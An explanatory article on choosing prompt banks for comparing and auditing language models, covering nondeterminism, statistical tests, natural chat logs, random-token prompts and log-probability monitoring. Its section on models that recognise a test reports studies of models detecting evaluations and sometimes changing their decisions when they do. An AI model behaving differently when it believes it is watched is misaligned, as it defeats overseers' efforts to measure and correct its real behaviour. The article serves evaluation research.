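# Choosing prompts for probing a language model: natural text, random and rare tokens, diagnostic tasks and adversarially selected prompts

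## What a query bank measures

A query bank is a fixed, recorded set of prompts that an investigator sends to every language model under study, so that differences between the responses come from the models and not from the questions. Researchers use query banks to map how models relate to one another, to check whether a company that rents out access to a model serves the one it advertises, and to notice when a model changes. Banks vary widely in size. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models on 10,000 prompts from 13 public test sets. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months with a single prompt, the letter "x". Sending 10,000 prompts every hour would cost far too much for routine monitoring, but a single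 letter cannot show how models answer science questions.

### From prompt to response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can handle. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, *Model Equality Testing*, 2024). The model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The serving software picks the next token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

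Temperature, written $T$, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, the software picks it with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5, and 62% and 38% at temperature 2. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1, so a token with probability 0.50 has a log probability of −0.69.

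How much of this an investigator sees depends on their access to the model. With text-only access, each response is one draw from the model's probabilities, so the investigator has to repeat a request many times to estimate them. If an update moves one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, a conventional test needs nearly 10,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An investigator who receives log probabilities sees the same change as a move from −0.69 to −0.65, and can detect it with a handful of responses if the values vary little enough between repeated requests.

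Few services offer that view. Chauvin and colleagues queried OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Newer models can be more restrictive. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers posted an error message stating that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that cannot run with reasoning switched off. Users have also lost some control over sampling. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature they set, according to OpenRouter's documentation.

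Access to the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, removes these limits. The investigator can compute the probability of every token after any text, including text another system wrote. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) used this to audit endpoints that return only text. The company ran the advertised model on its own machines and measured how unlikely each returned response was under that model.

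### Why identical requests get different responses

A model's responses to the same prompt vary when sampling at a temperature above zero. They also vary at temperature zero, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software chooses the order of summation based on the size of the batch. The last digits of a request's logits therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, when two tokens nearly tie for first place, a last-digit difference can change which one ranks first. Every later token is then conditioned on different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the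 computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch even though users can't control which batch their request lands in.

Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab identified varying batch size as the main cause in 2025, and wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, a program for running models, adopted that fix. The fix helps people who run their own models but does little for customers of commercial endpoints. Batching is also not the only cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, one after another, and responses could still differ depending on whether the server reused stored results from an earlier request. Successive requests may also reach different hardware.

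Over two weeks, Chauvin and colleagues recorded the log probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x", and the values fluctuated around a steady average. Investigators therefore have to treat each response as a draw from a distribution, even when the settings are supposed to make the output deterministic.

### Discrepancy and its average

The discrepancy $d(f(x), g(x))$ is a number that measures how far the responses of two models $f$ and $g$ to a prompt $x$ differ. The investigator chooses $d$. It can be 1 when two answers disagree and 0 when they agree, the average gap between two sets of log probabilities, or the distance between two embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The choice of $d$ limits what a comparison can find. As Gao and colleagues point out, a measure that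 only checks whether each answer passes an automatic test can be zero for two models that write different answers.

Most conclusions concern more than the prompts in the bank, so they need a target distribution $\mu$, the population of prompts about which the investigator wants to draw the conclusion. The average discrepancy is then

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,d(f(x), g(x))\,],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts from $\mu$, each counting as often as it occurs there, and over the run-to-run variation in the responses. If the investigator draws the bank at random from $\mu$, the plain mean over the bank estimates $D$. If the bank comes from somewhere else, the mean estimates some other population's $D$.

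Suppose two models agree on everything except computer code, so that $d$ is 1 on code and 0 elsewhere. For the same two models, $D$ is 0.05 among office workers who ask for code in 5% of their requests and 0.60 in a software company where the share is 60%.

Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that whether an endpoint passed could depend on the type of prompt. Fireworks' endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B passed their test on Wikipedia passages but failed it on programming problems and conversational instructions. Groq's endpoint for the same model failed only on the programming problems. Both endpoints would therefore have passed a test that used Wikipedia alone. However, the prompt types are not strictly comparable, because the audit allowed 50 tokens of response on the Wikipedia prompts and 250 on the others, and longer responses leave more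 room for a difference to show.

The mix of prompts in a bank often reflects convenience. Qiao and colleagues took about 876 prompts from each of eleven test sets and a smaller number from two sets of programming problems, so those two sets make up roughly 4% of the bank. Their mean distance summarizes that mixture fairly, and they caution that absolute distances depend on the prompts.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, published a close relative of $D$, which they call the stochastic functional distance. They draw $t$ prompts from $\mu$, turn each response into an embedding, and define

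$$d_f(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{t} \lVert f(x_j)-g(x_j)\rVert^2}\,\right],$$

where $f(x_j)$ now means the embedding of $f$'s response to the $j$-th prompt. This is the root of a sum and not a mean, which has two effects. It grows with the bank: if two models lie a distance $c$ apart on every prompt, the result is $c\sqrt{t}$, so distances from banks of different sizes are not comparable until one divides by $\sqrt{t}$. It also gives large differences extra weight. A pair of models that differ by 1 on each of 100 prompts gets a distance of 10, and so does a pair that differ by 10 on one prompt and agree on the other 99. The plain mean would be 1 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second.

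Wu and colleagues also checked how much their distances depend on $\mu$. They computed the distances once from two question-answering sets and once from two sets of sentence-completion tasks, and the two sets of distances correlated at 0.78. They conclude that the structure does not depend on the sampled data. That seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.78 leaves about 39% of the variance in one set of distances unexplained by the other.

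When responses vary from run to run, two copies of the same model usually have a $D$ above zero, because their responses rarely match exactly. A raw value of $D$ therefore needs a baseline, which can come from a null comparison, where the whole measurement is run on two copies of one model.

### Four purposes

The right $\mu$ and $d$ depend on what the investigator wants to know. An investigator who wants to estimate how often users will encounter a difference needs $\mu$ to be the users' own requests and $d$ to register what a user would notice. The size of $D$ is then the estimate.

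Detecting whether a model has changed at all requires only one prompt on which the distributions of responses before and after the change differ measurably. That prompt can be as unlike ordinary use as the letter "x", because most modifications alter all of a model's weights at once. However, detecting a difference this way doesn't reveal its cause. Chauvin and colleagues counted 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, but their method cannot tell a new model from new hardware. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

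To explain a difference, an investigator needs prompts that vary one thing at a time, so that a gap on some prompts but not others points to a particular ability or habit. To identify a model's origin, the investigator looks for traits that survive later modification. Wu and colleagues use distances between 305 models to work out which descend from which. Identifying origin can conflict directly with detecting changes. Chauvin and colleagues describe an identification tool, LLMmap, whose designers wrote queries meant to be insensitive to small changes in a model.

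### Testing for a difference

Responses vary even when the model stays the same, so the investigator has to check whether an observed gap is larger than chance would produce. A permutation test can check this with very few assumptions. To illustrate the test, suppose one prompt is sent three times to each of two models, and the log probability of the same token is recorded each time. The first model gives −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, and the second gives −1.5, −1.6 and −1.7.

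1. Compute a statistic from the real grouping. Here it is the absolute difference between the two means, 0.5.
2. Pool the six values and ignore which model each came from.
3. Split the pool into two groups of three in every possible way (there are 20) and compute the statistic for each split.
4. Count the splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. Only the real split and its mirror image qualify, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

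Step 3 works because, if the models are identical, the labels are arbitrary and the real split is just one of many equally likely splits. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) relies on it for valid p-values. It holds only if the investigator collects both sets of responses under the same conditions. If one model's responses all come from a busy afternoon and the other's all come from a quiet night, the labels are no longer arbitrary because they reflect server load.

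By convention, investigators declare a difference when the p-value falls below 0.05. The two sets of values in the example do not overlap, but the result still misses this threshold because the smallest p-value that 20 splits can give is 0.10. Four responses per model give 70 splits and a smallest p-value of 0.03. Ten per model, the number Chauvin and colleagues used in their experiments, give 184,756 splits, so software tries a random selection of them. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports the same limitation on real data, where the permutation test raised fewer false alarms than its nominal rate allowed when there were few units to shuffle.

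With a bank of many prompts, the shuffling has to stay within each prompt, or differences between easy and hard prompts will obscure the difference between the models. The test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) randomly swaps the two models' scores on each prompt, and its false-alarm rate stays within the set limit at any sample size. Because it compares only scores, it can miss a difference between two models that score equally well but produce different text.

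A test can raise a false alarm by declaring a difference between identical models, or it can miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a real difference, or one minus the miss rate. A report needs both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, because a test that never flags anything raises no false alarms but misses every difference. In its own evaluation of *API-TAIL*, TokenRhythm flagged no honest endpoint in its main set of 26 more than 6.9% of the time. Its power to detect a provider that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 for the main substitutes, depending on the models and the request settings. In the weakest case, using 400 requests raised the power from 0.33 to 0.62. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that two models are the same unless the investigator knows the test's power.

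ROC AUC summarises a test's performance over all thresholds. Chauvin and colleagues compared each model with itself 1,000 times and with each altered copy 1,000 times. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than a randomly chosen comparison of the model with itself, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Their method averaged 0.915, against 0.670 for a test that used text alone. Even with a high AUC, users of a test must still choose a threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests on 189 endpoints would produce about 227 false alarms a day, and Chauvin and colleagues required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations in their live monitoring.

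### The kinds of prompt

Investigators fill query banks with six kinds of prompt.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural prompt | Text that people wrote for their own purposes | "The British Arab Commercial Bank PLC (BACB) is an international wholesale bank…", from Wikipedia, which Gao and colleagues asked models to continue |
| Random-token prompt | Vocabulary items drawn by chance, with no intended meaning | "disdain chapel intention gymnast activation…", from Wu and colleagues, who drew whole words instead of tokens |
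| Rare-token prompt | A prompt containing tokens that the model seldom or never met in training | "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username with its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary |
| Diagnostic task | A constructed prompt with a known correct behaviour, built to isolate one ability | "The keys to the cabinet", after which "are" should be more probable than "is" |
| Adversarially selected prompt | A prompt kept because a search found that it exposes a failure or a large difference | "What is 17 × 24?", kept from thousands of sums because one model answers 408 and the other 418 |
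| Neutral control prompt | A prompt with little content, or content unrelated to the hypothesis, used to measure a baseline | "x", though Chauvin and colleagues used it to detect changes |

The categories overlap, and a prompt's category can depend on how it entered the bank. The multiplication question is a diagnostic task if the investigator wrote it to test arithmetic, and an adversarially selected prompt if it was picked by a search for disagreements.

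Three points remain in dispute. The evidence is mixed on whether results from one kind of prompt carry over to another, for instance whether models that respond alike to random words also respond alike to users. Researchers also disagree on how small a difference should count as "no difference", since honest providers of the same model choose different temperatures, hidden instructions and numerical precision. Finally, prompts that an investigator kept because two models differ on them will show a difference, and inferring anything from this about unselected prompts requires care.

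## The case for natural text

Investigators usually want to know how models behave in real use, and natural prompts are the only kind they can draw at random from real use. The strongest version of the argument is that only such prompts can justify claims about real use. Investigators who sample users' requests at random don't need a theory of which topics matter or where two models are likely to differ, because each type of request appears in the sample about as often as users send it. With any other set of prompts, they have to argue separately that the mean discrepancy carries over to users, a condition that Qiao and colleagues attach to their own mean over benchmark questions.

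The best evidence for using natural text comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly sampled conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as disallowed sexual content, and compared the counts with what happened after the newer model's release. They also made forecasts from real prompts that OpenAI had kept because they had previously provoked misbehaviour. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample were right about the direction of the change 92% of the time, while forecasts from the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Real users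 wrote both sets, so prompts need to be randomly sampled as well as realistic.

The forecasts of absolute rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between their test set-up and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the largest error from using an earlier period's conversations would have been about 2.5-fold. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study, because it relies on private conversations.

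### Where natural prompts come from

Outside investigators mostly use two public chat logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected one, *WildChat*, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. The other, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Zhao and colleagues compared the two logs.

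| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users (WildChat counts IP addresses) | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| Mean length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| User messages flagged as toxic by OpenAI's filter | 6.1% | 3.1% (from a sample of 1,000) |

WildChat's users needed no account, and many found the service through Reddit or through Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that the data may contain too many technical users and too much toxic content. Their classifier labelled only 6.7% of a sample of English conversations as coding questions, fewer than they expected, and 61.9% as general assistance and creative writing. *WildVis* (2024) identifies a cluster of requests for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator. *AI Fiction in the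 Wild* (2026) cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat compared with a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in daily traffic in the larger, later release, much of it not conversation, and discards everything from September 2024 onwards.

Prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M count as natural, but the log is skewed towards people testing models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes its conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats them as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

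Newer logs are also skewed. ShareChat collects conversations that users chose to make public, and presumably people share the ones they find striking. 73% of its 129,584 conversations come from ChatGPT, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) takes its coding-agent sessions mainly from DataClaw, a tool programmers use to publish their own session histories.

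Encyclopedia text and computer code are easier to obtain than chat logs, but people did not write them to a chatbot, so the investigator has to add an instruction such as "continue the paragraph". Wikipedia is also edited, formal prose that appears in most models' training data. Investigators who want code often use HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI's researchers wrote as a test, so it is strictly a diagnostic task.

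Williams and colleagues tested how much a skewed source of prompts reduces accuracy by repeating their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model instead of OpenAI's own recent traffic. The average error in the predicted rates rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. These results may also overstate how well WildChat would work for other companies' models, since its users were talking to OpenAI's.

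### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing for customers who see only text and want to know whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. The customer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of responses come from the same distribution. The main prompt set was 25 random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian. Gao and colleagues sampled continuations of each passage at temperature 1, collecting an average of 10 from the endpoint and 10 from the trusted copy.

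Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two responses are. They chose a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both responses have the same token. For one prompt, let $y$ and $y'$ be two responses from the trusted copy and $z$ and $z'$ two responses from the endpoint. Then

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

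The first two terms measure how similar each model's responses are to one another, and the third measures how similar the responses are across the two models. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Averaged over prompts, the MMD is a version of $D$ with a baseline of zero, but individual estimates scatter around that baseline and still need a significance test.

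Suppose the trusted copy returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint returns "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two responses from each source match in two positions. The four pairs across sources match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1, so the estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. Gao and colleagues scale the kernel so that a response's similarity to itself is 1, which here means dividing by 3 and gives an estimate of 0.67.

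The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words occur together. Suppose one model outputs "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another outputs "yes no" and "no yes" equally often. Each word is equally likely in each position for both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because kernels that can detect every difference need far more responses.

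In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save money) or watermarked (adjusted so that software can recognise their text). It was much weaker against the mildest quantization, 16-bit precision. Gao and colleagues also trained a Llama model further on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. A bank of natural text can therefore reveal a change in a domain it does not cover.

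The test flagged 11 of the 31 commercial endpoints. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Auditing the cheapest endpoint on all three sets of prompts cost less than two cents. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers in the audit. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

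The most natural prompts, those from Wikipedia, exposed the fewest failures among the endpoints serving the two 8B models. Three endpoints failed on Wikipedia, compared with five on HumanEval and five on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by a language model. Gao and colleagues suggest that HumanEval and UltraChat require more knowledge and so are more sensitive to changes such as quantization, though those tests also allowed longer responses.

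Twenty-five passages cover very little of what people ask. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one response per prompt from the endpoint and compares it with about 100 responses from a trusted copy. An investigator could cover ten times as many prompts this way with the same number of paid requests.

### What a random sample can miss

Even a bank of 1,000 prompts is small when differences are rare. Suppose two models differ on 1 prompt in 10,000 in the target distribution. The probability that 1,000 random prompts include at least one of these is

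$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095.$$

More than nine out of ten such banks would show no difference. To have a 95% chance of including a prompt that shows one, the investigator would need about 30,000 prompts. The same arithmetic applies at OpenAI's scale. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have the same 9.5% chance of containing it.

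If 1,000 prompts show no difference, the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that trigger one is about 0.3%. When that share is $p$, the probability of seeing no difference in 1,000 prompts is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. More generally, after $n$ prompts with no difference, the bound is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a service that handles a million requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 requests a day that trigger a difference.

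Both results assume that a prompt that can trigger a difference does so every time. If the difference appears only half the time, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%. They also assume that the prompts are independent draws, which fails when one person contributes many similar requests. WildChat holds about five conversations per IP address, so an investigator can reduce the problem by taking one from each address. This is impossible with LMSYS-Chat-1M because, as *RAW* (2026) points out, its public release contains no user identifiers. The bound also applies only to the population that supplied the sample. A thousand prompts from WildChat provide evidence about people who used a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024, but much less about a bank's customers today.

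Natural text can miss rare differences, but these hardly matter to users who almost never meet them. If $d$ runs from 0 to 1, a difference on 1 prompt in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to $D$. This argument holds when the aim is to estimate what users experience on average, but fails when the rare case is severe, such as usable instructions for a weapon. For an investigator who only needs to know whether a model has changed, log probabilities after a single letter are cheaper and more sensitive than natural text. Searching a chat log for questions on which two models disagree would find rare differences sooner, but those questions would no longer be a random sample.

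### Natural text as a guide to a model's origin

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that code worked better than ordinary text for detecting whether one model derives from another. Their method, ZeroPrint, replaces a few words in a prompt with near-synonyms and records how the embedding of the response changes, and the pattern of changes serves as the model's fingerprint. They built fingerprints from five sources and measured how well each separated related pairs of models from unrelated ones. HumanEval's code gave a ROC AUC of 0.720 and Wikipedia 0.698, followed by three sets of questions, DROP (0.676), SQuAD (0.665) and TruthfulQA (0.622).

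Shao and colleagues attribute the ranking to the structure of code. A function has fewer reasonable completions than a paragraph, so models with a common ancestor behave less consistently on text. The ranking is less certain than this explanation suggests, partly because the default fingerprint uses only two base prompts. Code came first on both measures, but on the stricter one, which considers only false-positive rates up to 5%, TruthfulQA came second and Wikipedia last.

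The result limits the case for natural text but does not refute it. Inconsistency among related models is noise to an investigator tracing a model's origin, but investigators who want to know what users will notice need to measure it, because if a fine-tuned copy continues ordinary paragraphs differently from its parent, users will see different text.

### Models that recognise a test

The other main argument for natural prompts is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case a comparison on test-like prompts measures behaviour that users may never see. Two models can also differ in how readily they recognise tests, which could by itself produce a discrepancy between them. This argument has grown stronger as models have improved.

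Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real traffic or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clue was usually the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 answered replayed user conversations, the rates on this and two other measures of test awareness were at most 2.6 times those for real traffic.

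Li and colleagues found recognition that was well above chance but less complete. They asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use, and obtained ROC AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each of three commercial families did best. They caution that their public transcripts of real use probably don't match any company's actual traffic. The model that had written the responses accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts, and every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Some of the apparent recognition of prompts is therefore recognition of a response style. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses models' internal activations instead of asking them. In six models with public weights, a simple classifier based on these activations separates test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7.

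Li and colleagues measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it acts on that recognition. There is less evidence on the latter. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. These mentions also appeared to affect the model's decisions more often in the tests than in replayed conversations.

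A model told that it is in real use may still treat the situation as an evaluation. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the probability of this was 15% to 55%, apparently because of how the prompts were worded.

Better imitations of users have not helped much either. In one experiment, researchers used WildChat to build generators of realistic user prompts and connected one to Petri, a program that plays the user in automated audits. A judge model was shown each audit alongside a real conversation and had to identify the audit. When the judge saw only the first message, the generator raised the share of audits it mistook for real conversations from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The share did not improve when the judge saw whole audits, because it could still recognize them by their harmful scenarios and the way the conversations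 escalated. Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem because the earlier turns are real too.

Some tests have no real conversations to replay. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between a model recognizing a test from its artificial environment and recognizing it from the task itself. Better engineering can reduce the first, but the second may be unavoidable, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so no log contains natural prompts for it.

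## The case for random and rare tokens

An investigator who only wants to know whether two models differ can use meaningless prompts, because most modifications change all of a model's weights and so shift its response to almost anything. With random tokens, the investigator also doesn't have to choose a subject, which is useful when nobody outside the company knows what it has changed. Random prompts are unlimited in number, and a long random sequence is almost certain to be new to every model.

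This argument applies to detecting a difference, not to measuring how large it will be for users.

### Ways to draw random tokens

Random-token prompts differ in how much of ordinary language they keep. The first two examples in this table come from *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), in which Krishna, Tomar and colleagues tested copying models with nonsense queries, using two methods of drawing words.

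| Method | What it keeps | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw, where every entry is equally likely | The vocabulary | Word frequencies, topic and word order | "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration" |
| Draw by frequency, where common entries are more likely | How often each word occurs in ordinary text | Topic and word order | "a of Wood, curate him and the" |
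| Shuffled natural text | All the words of one passage, and so its topic and length | Word order and the meaning that depends on it | "mat the on cat sat the" |

A uniform draw from a full vocabulary is not entirely neutral, because it reflects the text that developers used to build the vocabulary. Cohere's Command R has about 255,000 entries in many languages, and a uniform draw from it mixes scripts and word fragments in a way that no writer would. Krishna and colleagues avoided much of this by drawing uniformly from only the 10,000 most frequent words on Wikipedia.

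Of the three, shuffled text is the closest to natural text, so a model's responses to it are the most likely to predict its responses to ordinary prompts. Repeating a random sequence turns it into a diagnostic task, because a model can then predict the second copy from the first.

### Converting tokens to text and back

Most commercial services accept text, not token numbers, so the investigator has to convert the drawn tokens to text. The service's tokenizer then splits that text into tokens again, and these may not match the ones drawn. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from small pieces and merges neighbours according to a fixed list of rules. If the investigator draws "th" followed by "e", the service receives "the" and will probably treat it as one token.

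Some vocabulary entries can never survive the conversion. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, sort vocabularies into categories that an investigator can use as a filter:

1. Remove special tokens, the control markers that developers add by hand, for example to show where a sequence begins. A service may delete such a marker or obey it as a command. Land and Bartolo find them by looking for names in angle or square brackets.
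2. Remove tokens that contain only part of a character. Computers store many characters as two to four bytes, and some tokens hold only some of those bytes, so they do not correspond to any text.
3. Convert each remaining token to text and back, and remove it if a different token comes out. More than 1,400 emoji tokens in Command R fail this test.
4. Draw the sequence, convert the whole of it to text and back, and discard it if anything has changed.

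The last step is necessary because two tokens that survive separately can still merge when they are adjacent. It also slightly biases the draw against tokens that merge easily. An investigator with the model's weights can avoid the problem by feeding in token IDs directly. But when two models have different vocabularies, no sequence is a uniform draw for both. Whole words, which Wu and colleagues used for their random prompts, are a reasonable compromise.

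### Nonsense queries that copied a model

Researchers first showed how much nonsense prompts can reveal in work on model extraction, in which an attacker queries someone else's model and trains a copy on the responses. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, for four tasks. They then queried each fine-tuned model with either random words or text based on Wikipedia and trained copies on its responses, using as many queries as the original had training examples. Random words gave usable results on three of the four tasks. The task of finding answers in a paragraph is scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between two answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

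| Task | Original model | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding the answer to a question in a paragraph | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |

On the fourth task, answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, training on random words failed to converge.

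The copies made from random words came surprisingly close to the originals, but those made from Wikipedia text were better on every task. On question answering, the hardest task, random words needed ten times as many queries as Wikipedia text to reach about the same score, 85.8 F1.

The random queries also had some structure. For question answering, Krishna and colleagues built each question from words in the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. Without the opening word and the question mark, the copy's score fell from 79.1 to 71.0. The Wikipedia version paired the same kind of scrambled question with a real paragraph, so neither version used fully natural prompts. In one comparison, drawing the paragraph's words by frequency gave 80.7 F1, while drawing them uniformly gave 72.6.

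Each copy also started from the same public BERT model as the original. When Krishna and colleagues trained a different network that did not start from BERT, it reached at best 55.9 F1 with random queries, compared with 79.5 with the original questions. The random queries transferred the last stage of training to a model that had already been trained on English text.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to query banks, they trained five question-answering models that differed only in the random seed, the number that controls the chance elements of training. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1 on the standard test. The average agreement between pairs of models was 90.4 F1 on ordinary test questions, 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on the random ones. Measured as 100 minus agreement, disagreement was about six times as large on random queries (58.8) as on ordinary questions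 (9.6). A random-token bank would therefore be good for telling these models apart, but it would greatly exaggerate how differently they behave for users.

Random queries can also produce no contrast between models. Krishna and colleagues trained another model on a question set in which a third of the questions had no answer, so it could label a question unanswerable. It gave that label to 97.2% of the random queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia ones. If two chatbots both respond to nonsense by asking what the user meant, comparing their text may show almost no difference, even if they differ widely on sensible requests. An investigator who can see log probabilities may still find a difference between the two replies.

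### One letter and its log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues took the case for meaningless prompts to its extreme with Log Probability Tracking, the method behind their hourly monitoring of commercial endpoints. The investigator sends the letter "x", asks for one token of response, and records the log probabilities of the most probable tokens. After collecting several such lists from each of two models, or from one endpoint at two times, the investigator averages each token's log probability. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages,

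$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i-\bar{b}_i\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in any of the lists, and $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second sets.

Suppose three tokens average −0.7, −1.2 and −2.5 in the first set and −0.8, −1.2 and −2.3 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so $S$ is 0.1. A service returns only the top few tokens, so a token may appear in some lists but not others. When a token is missing from a list, the method uses the lowest value on that list, because the token's true value cannot be higher. A permutation test then turns $S$ into a p-value.

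Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find the smallest modification to a model that a test can detect. They made 58 altered copies of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, giving 290 variants. Some copies were trained for 1 to 512 more steps, with each step using a single GPT-4 conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Others had random noise added to every weight, or lost between 1 in 1,024 and all of their weights. To imitate a busy server, the researchers processed the prompts they were testing in the same batches as other people's requests.

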